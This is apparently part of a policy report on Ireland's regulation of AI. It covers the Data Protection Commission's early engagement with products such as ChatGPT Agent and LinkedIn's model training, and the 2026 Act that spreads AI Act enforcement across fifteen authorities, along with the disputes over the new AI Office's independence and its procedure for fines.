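A Data Protection Commission (2026) summary of the study, published in September, counts about 180 AI products and services over the five years. They include chatbots, agents, facial recognition, recommender systems and age checks, from companies such as Apple, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report* (Linkomies) reports that AI now accounts for 25% of the DPC's engagement with companies and other organisations, and that generative AI makes up 79% of that AI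 engagement. In 2021, AI's share was one in 35, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *GDPR remains ‘fundamental’ to AI regulation*.

Most of these engagements ended in recommendations, and transparency was the most common subject. *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, 2026) gives a figure of 72% for transparency. The article calls the recommendations "decisions", which is misleading because they are not binding. The DPC also says it secured improvements on the legal basis for processing, on using less data and on protecting children.

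If supervisors find a breach that the company will not fix, the DPC can go to the High Court, as it did against X, or open a statutory inquiry, which may end in an order or a fine. Companies therefore have good reason to cooperate with supervision, although it is formally voluntary. In 2025 the DPC itself initiated 200 of its 352 supervision engagements with multinational technology companies, across all subjects and not only AI.

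The annual report describes several launches in enough detail to see what supervision achieved:

| Product | DPC informed | Launch or planned start | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, facial recognition to catch scam adverts that use celebrities' images | September 2024 | March 2025 | Clearer notices about which photos Meta uses and how long it keeps data |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Agent | February 2025 | July 2025 | Clearer safety and privacy information, including a warning to monitor the agent |
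| Etsy, customer support chatbot | March 2025 | September 2025 | Link to an explanatory article, stated retention periods |
| LinkedIn, training on members' data | March 2025 | November 2025 | Less data from a shorter period, filters for sensitive content, better exclusion of under-18s, clearer notices |

Each review took between five and eight months, though the companies may have needed some of that time anyway. LinkedIn changed which data it would use, but in the other three cases the changes were to what users read. In the ChatGPT Agent review, the DPC asked for a technical demonstration and OpenAI showed it the agent's safeguards, but the changes the DPC lists afterwards are all to notices and help pages.

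Figures like these are good evidence of how busy the DPC is and what worries it, but weak evidence that it makes products safer. A recommendation to rewrite a privacy notice counts the same as one to stop using children's data, and a company may adopt changes it was already planning. The figures also don't show how many products beyond the 180 reached the market without any contact with the DPC. Above all, the DPC is describing its own work, using plans that only it, the companies and sometimes other regulators have seen. The DPC received Meta's report on its facial recognition tool in August 2025, and the report later went to other EDPB members. The only result from it in the annual report is that public figures and their teams had given Meta positive feedback.

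### Whether private engagement works better than fines

Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry and a member of Ireland's AI Advisory Council, described Irish regulators as facilitators rather than punishers at a Dublin conference covered by EDRM (2026). He meant this as praise, and he has an interest in such regulators because he advises companies on AI launches. But the DPC's handling of LinkedIn supports his description. Its inquiry into LinkedIn's advertising took about six years, while its review of LinkedIn's AI training took eight months and reduced the data involved before training was due to start. Acting early matters more for AI than for advertising, because removing someone's data from a trained model is much harder than leaving it out.

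The Data Protection Commission's most recent and most impressive result appears in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, which reports that several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their AI agents could read. An agent with access to someone's inbox also sees what other people wrote, probably without their knowledge. The companies dropped these plans after the DPC told them that such training would break the GDPR. A fine several years later could hardly have protected the people concerned as well. Only some of the companies have made commitments on sensitive data, such as health information, and talks continue.

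The same statement shows why critics object to this approach. According to Telecompaper's *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge*, the DPC did not name the companies, so users cannot tell whether their email provider has made the commitment, and journalists and researchers cannot check whether the companies are keeping it. The DPC says it will ensure that they do, but a commitment is harder to enforce than an order because breaking it is not in itself an offence under the GDPR.

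Private engagement also leaves the law unsettled. A formal decision explains the regulator's reasoning, so companies that never spoke to the DPC can learn from it. The DPC's study offers guidance, but companies can disagree with it without having to prove their point in court. Mason Hayes & Curran's *Headlines from the DPC's Annual Report 2024* quotes the DPC as saying that engagement gives no company "carte blanche or advance approval". Meta and LinkedIn are therefore training AI on Europeans' posts without a ruling from their lead regulator on whether this is lawful.

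The DPC can use both early engagement and formal inquiries. It got X to stop using the posts in 2024 and could still open an inquiry into the same conduct. Early engagement has produced changes, most clearly at LinkedIn and in the plans for private messages, and it would be a mistake to give that up for more fines that companies do not pay for years. The weakness is that formal inquiries barely progress. The DPC could make its early engagement easier to trust by publishing its recommendations and the companies' follow-up reports after each launch, with trade secrets removed.

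## Ireland's 2026 Act and its fifteen enforcement authorities

Ireland divided enforcement of the AI Act among 15 authorities instead of giving it all to the DPC, whose share is mostly AI used by police, border officials and courts. A new AI Office of Ireland (Oifig IS na hÉireann) coordinates the 15, but the 2026 Act gives it no power to investigate or fine a company. Another backlog like the DPC's is unlikely under this arrangement. The arrangement's weak points are funding, the office's closeness to the government department that promotes the AI industry, and uses of AI that have no obvious regulator among the 15.

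### How Ireland made the law

The government approved this "distributed model" on 4 March 2025 and extended it on 22 July, according to Mondaq's *Irish Government Publishes General Scheme of AI Bill* (2026). Regulations published on 29 July, four days before the EU's deadline, designated the first authorities. In September the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment (2025) welcomed all 15 authorities to a committee preparing for the new system.

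Member states also had to adopt rules on penalties by 2 August 2025, but Ireland adopted its rules almost a year late. Until then, its authorities had no procedure for fining anyone under the AI Act, although the first prohibitions had applied since February 2025.

The last stage was hurried. Parliament's enterprise committee held hearings on an outline of the Bill on 4 February, 15 April, 6 May and 13 May 2026, and the government published the Bill itself on 19 June. On 23 June, Lynch and Davis noted that the committee had still not published its report on the outline. McCann FitzGerald's *Keeping Pace with the AI Act* (2026) records that the Dáil, the lower house, debated the Bill from 24 to 30 June. President Catherine Connolly signed the Act on 21 July. Matheson's *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 signed into law* (2026) notes that parliament made no changes to the Bill, which the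 law firm calls "somewhat unusual".

Six days after the signature, the Digital Omnibus amended the EU law that the Irish Act implements. The government had already promised a second Act for the autumn to deal with the amendments.

### Who supervises what

This table groups the 15 authorities by the field they already work in:

| Field | Authorities |
|---|---|
| Finance | Central Bank of Ireland |
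| Consumer protection | Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (CCPC) |
| Media and telecoms | Coimisiún na Meán (the media regulator), Commission for Communications Regulation |
| Work | Health and Safety Authority, Workplace Relations Commission |
| Health | Health Products Regulatory Authority, Health Service Executive |
| Energy and water | Commission for Regulation of Utilities |
| Transport | Commission for Railway Regulation, Marine Survey Office, National Transport Authority, Minister for Transport |
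| Enterprise and certification | Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment |
| Police, borders and justice | DPC |

Fourteen of them are market surveillance authorities. The Minister for Transport only vets the independent certifiers of some products.

The DPC's designation under Article 74(8) of the AI Act covers high-risk systems for law enforcement, migration and border control, the administration of justice and democratic processes, including biometric systems for those purposes. Examples include a facial recognition system that police use on recorded video and software that helps officials assess asylum claims. The 2026 Act did not change this designation. Most users of such systems are public bodies, and the 2026 Act caps a public body's fine at €1 million.

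The Data Protection Commission, whose GDPR record is contested, will therefore have little to do with commercial AI under the AI Act, though it still supervises the personal data involved. It takes part in any regulatory sandbox that uses personal data. It is also one of nine "fundamental rights" bodies, including the Ombudsman for Children and the Electoral Commission, that can demand documents about high-risk systems. If the documents are not enough to show whether someone's rights were infringed, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to act. The Irish Act requires the authority to consider the request and tell the body that made it what it proposes to do.

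### What the AI Office of Ireland can do

Ireland created a national AI office, which the EU does not require, because 14 market surveillance authorities could easily interpret the same rules differently. Lynch and Davis list its main functions: coordinating the authorities, helping them share information, supporting their joint investigations, giving them access to technical and legal experts, and promoting AI innovation and literacy. The office is also Ireland's single point of contact for the Commission and the public. It must set up at least one sandbox and keep a register of prohibited practices and serious incidents.

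None of these functions lets the office order an authority to open a case or take over one that has stalled. People can complain to the office, but it has to rely on one of the authorities to investigate.

In the summer, Matheson understood that the government intended to make the office a market surveillance authority by regulations "in the coming weeks". The government has a good legal reason to do so, because the AI Act requires the single point of contact to be a market surveillance authority. But the 2026 Act names the authorities that can refer a case for a fine, and the office is not among them. Regulations alone would probably not give it that power. If the second Act does, the office would bring cases before adjudicators it had nominated and assigned.

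### How independent the office is

Section 9 of the Act makes the office "independent in the performance of its functions", while section 11 lets the Minister for Enterprise direct it in writing to comply with government policy on AI. Limits on the minister's power make the two sections easier to reconcile. The minister cannot issue directions on adjudication and fines, coordination of the authorities, information sharing or access to experts, and must put every direction before both houses of parliament. The power therefore applies mainly to the office's promotional work, and a minister could not use it to protect a company from an investigation.

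Appointments and money give the minister more influence. The minister chose the first board without the independent selection process that will apply to later members, and the office needs approval from two ministers to hire staff. The board has seven members. According to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Minister Burke approves appointment of members to Oifig IS na hÉireann Board* (2026), the chair, Mary Doyle, is a former senior civil servant, and the others include two professors who served on the government's AI Advisory Council and two AI executives from private companies. One member, Michelle Kearney, works in the department, where she led the creation of the office. She knows the office well, but a serving official is an odd choice for the board of a body meant to be independent of her employer.

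The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission, a state body, objected to the plan at the hearing on 13 May. Irish Legal News' *Concerns raised over independence, coherence and transparency in proposed AI law* (2026) reports that the commission considered the proposed system short of resources and not independent or transparent enough. It argued that ministerial control over the office conflicted with the AI Act, which requires national authorities to act independently. Its chief commissioner, Liam Herrick, said Ireland could end up with a system that "prioritises speed and industry interests over accountability".

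Herrick's organisation was commenting on the February outline, which let the office decide how to run the sandboxes. The Act went against the organisation's advice by having the minister make the regulations, which can include the criteria for choosing participants. This is more relevant to the fear of forum shopping than section 11 is, because a sandbox can shield a company from fines.

The ICCL had raised the issue of independence in October 2025, when the future office was still part of the department. It told parliament's AI committee that the office needed its own budget, a commissioner and enough technical experts, "similar to the Data Protection Commission", the public broadcaster RTÉ reported. The ICCL is one of the DPC's harshest critics, but its complaint about the GDPR was how the DPC used its powers, and it wanted the new office to have a similar legal form. The Law Society of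 Ireland's *AI office should be independent* (2025) reports that the ICCL also wanted a public register of all algorithmic systems in public bodies. The register in the 2026 Act is much narrower.

In its interim report of December 2025, the AI committee called for the regulators to have independence, resources and technical experts, according to eolas Magazine's *Artificial intelligence report*. One reason it gave was that the state uses AI itself and should not have a conflict of interest when it supports the regulators.

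Opposition deputies took up the same points in the Dáil. In a speech summarised in Videoparlament's *Paul Murphy*, the left-wing deputy objected to placing the office under the enterprise minister because he thought this would put industry growth ahead of public safety. According to Videoparlament's *Rose Conway-Walsh*, the deputy from Sinn Féin, the largest opposition party, welcomed the office but said it would need independence, staff and funding. She also asked for trade union and human rights expertise on the board. The published biographies show several links to charities and AI ethics work, but none to a trade union.

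The government responds that the office is a "strong, independent institution", as the enterprise minister, Peter Burke, put it (quoted in Lynch and Davis). The text of the Act mostly supports Burke on enforcement. The critics have a better case on staffing and on the sandboxes, where the minister can shape the office's work without giving it any directions.

These objections are about independence and resources, and the accounts of the debate do not record anyone warning that AI companies would choose Ireland in search of a lenient regulator. That is less of a worry without a one-stop-shop, but the government does little to calm such fears by advertising the new law to the industry. In the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026), the junior minister for AI, Niamh Smyth, said the Act strengthened Ireland's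 position as a "digital regulatory hub" and noted that many leading AI model providers were already there.

### From complaint to fine

Suppose a call centre in Cork uses software that infers employees' emotions from their voices, which the AI Act prohibits. An employee complains to the Workplace Relations Commission, which is probably the right authority.

The commission's officers can enter the call centre, search it and seize material. Obstructing them is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. If they find that the company has broken the prohibition, they can issue a prohibition notice that takes effect at once. The company has seven working days to appeal to the District Court, and the notice stays in force during the appeal unless the court suspends it. Ignoring the notice is also a crime, but the maximum penalty is only a €5,000 fine and six months in prison.

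The administrative fine is a separate and much longer process:

1. An officer sends the company a notice of suspected non-compliance, with the evidence, and the company can respond. The commission may publish the notice.
2. If the officer still suspects a breach, the commission can agree to refer the case. The AI Office of Ireland then assigns an independent adjudicator.
3. The company has at least 30 days to make written submissions. The adjudicator can demand evidence, hold a hearing if the facts are in dispute, and put a question of law to the High Court.
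4. The adjudicator decides on the balance of probabilities and sets the fine, in this case up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.
5. The commission has 14 working days to adopt the finding, or to drop the case if it is not satisfied that there was a breach.
6. The company has 28 working days to appeal to the High Court. If it does not, the commission must ask the same court to confirm the fine.

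The fine has no legal effect until the High Court has confirmed it or dealt with the appeal. Ireland has therefore kept the step that delays payment of GDPR fines, but narrowed it. If there is no appeal, the court must accept the adjudicator's findings of fact and confirm the decision unless there is a fundamental error of law or the fine is clearly excessive. If the company appeals, it must set out all its grounds and evidence at the start, and it can go on to the Court of Appeal only on a point of law of exceptional public importance. These rules could shorten disputes like LinkedIn's.

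The fixed periods in the list add up to about three months, but Lynch and Davis describe no time limit for the investigation or the adjudicator's decision. The equivalent stages were the slowest in the DPC's WhatsApp and Facebook cases. Under the 2026 Act, an officer, the authority and an outside adjudicator must also each be convinced, whereas the DPC's commissioners decide a GDPR case themselves. This protects companies against an arbitrary regulator, but it gives a hesitant authority two opportunities to drop a case, once before the adjudicator is involved and once after.

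Eleven authorities, including the DPC, use this procedure. The Central Bank uses its existing sanctions system for financial firms and can add the AI Act's fines to its usual penalties. The CCPC gets a new procedure, in which it decides both whether there was an infringement and how much to fine. It can also open an investigation at the request of an authority in another member state, which would help a German regulator whose target is in Dublin. The Minister for Enterprise is also a market surveillance authority but is not on the list of those that can refer a case to an adjudicator.

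Irish officers can also join investigations with authorities from other countries, and can enter premises for that purpose with a District Court warrant.

### One overloaded regulator or fifteen small ones

The department says it chose to divide the work among regulators to build on Ireland's "existing regulatory experience". This argument is convincing where a regulator already inspects the same companies. The Health Products Regulatory Authority knows how to judge whether a medical device is safe, and the Central Bank knows how lenders assess borrowers. A single AI regulator would have to learn both. Dividing the work also limits the damage one slow authority can do, since a backlog at the rail regulator would not hold up a case about insurance.

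Business groups have supported the new office mainly as a source of help. Ibec's *Technology Ireland Reaction to Budget 2026* (2025) welcomed its funding and asked for more money for AI skills training. In a statement reported by TechCentral.ie, Digital Business Ireland, which represents 8,500 businesses, supported the office as the central coordinator and welcomed the government's promise to promote AI in Irish companies.

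The model is weaker where a company or a use of AI does not fit into one sector. The Central Bank supervises a bank's credit-scoring system, the Workplace Relations Commission probably supervises the bank's recruitment software, and the DPC supervises the personal data in both. If one supplier made both systems and the same fault affects both, two authorities have to notice that they are looking at the same problem. Education is harder still, because the AI Act treats software that marks exams or decides admissions as high-risk, but none of the 15 authorities is an education regulator. One of them will have to supervise this software outside its usual field.

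All 14 market surveillance authorities also have older duties. If the Commission for Railway Regulation has to choose between a track inspection and an AI inquiry, it will rightly choose the track inspection. Under the GDPR, Ireland had one regulator that worked only on data protection, so anyone could count its cases and criticise the total. Neglect is harder to see when it is spread across 14 bodies. The Act partly addresses this by requiring the authorities to send the AI Office of Ireland copies of their annual reports to the European Commission. The office could easily show which authorities are active by publishing the combined figures.

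The Act's other remedies are a cooperation forum, agreements between authorities and the shared pool of experts. The pool is probably the most important. Few people understand both machine learning and product law, and a small regulator can hardly compete for them with the technology companies in Dublin. But the pool only works if the office can afford to hire such people. Budget 2026 allocated €1.4 million to set up the office, according to eolas Magazine's *Technology and innovation report*. That is about 5% of the DPC's budget for 2025, and less than half of the extra €3 million that the DPC received in the same budget. At €90,000 a person, it would pay for about 15 people and nothing else. The comparison with the DPC is a little unfair, because the enforcing authorities have their own budgets, but the office was meant to supply the expertise they lack.

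Spain, by contrast, was the first member state to create a dedicated AI supervision agency, AESIA. It acts as a market surveillance authority, serves as the single point of contact and supports innovation, combining functions that Ireland has separated. A specialist agency can build expertise faster and has no older duties to put first, but it could also become overloaded, as the DPC did. Spain has not centralised all supervision, since the government's 2025 draft law left some uses to the data protection agency and the financial supervisors. Neither country has handled enough AI Act cases to show which model works better.

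### The position in December 2026

The office's first chief executive, Paul Byrne, came from the Medical Council, the doctors' regulator, where he was responsible for education, innovation and AI. He had earlier worked for the utilities regulator, one of the 15 enforcement authorities. Because Byrne has spent his career in regulation rather than the technology industry, he is unlikely to face the criticism that followed Niamh Sweeney's appointment to the DPC. The department expected the office to be operational by 2 August.

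The Act takes effect only by ministerial order, and can do so in stages. The government does not appear to have published the second Act it promised for autumn, or announced how many people work in the office. Kitson (2026) reported in *Digital Business Ireland welcomes budget measures to support AI adoption* that the October 2026 budget included money for the office to promote AI literacy, but the report gave no amount and mentioned no money for enforcement.

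No Irish authority appears to have announced a fine or a formal case under the AI Act by early December. That is not yet a sign of leniency, because the office was due to open only four months earlier and the high-risk rules, which will make up most of the authorities' work, do not apply until December 2027. The prohibitions and most transparency duties already apply, and an Irish authority could now take a case such as that of the call centre in Cork, if the minister has brought the necessary parts of the 2026 Act into force.
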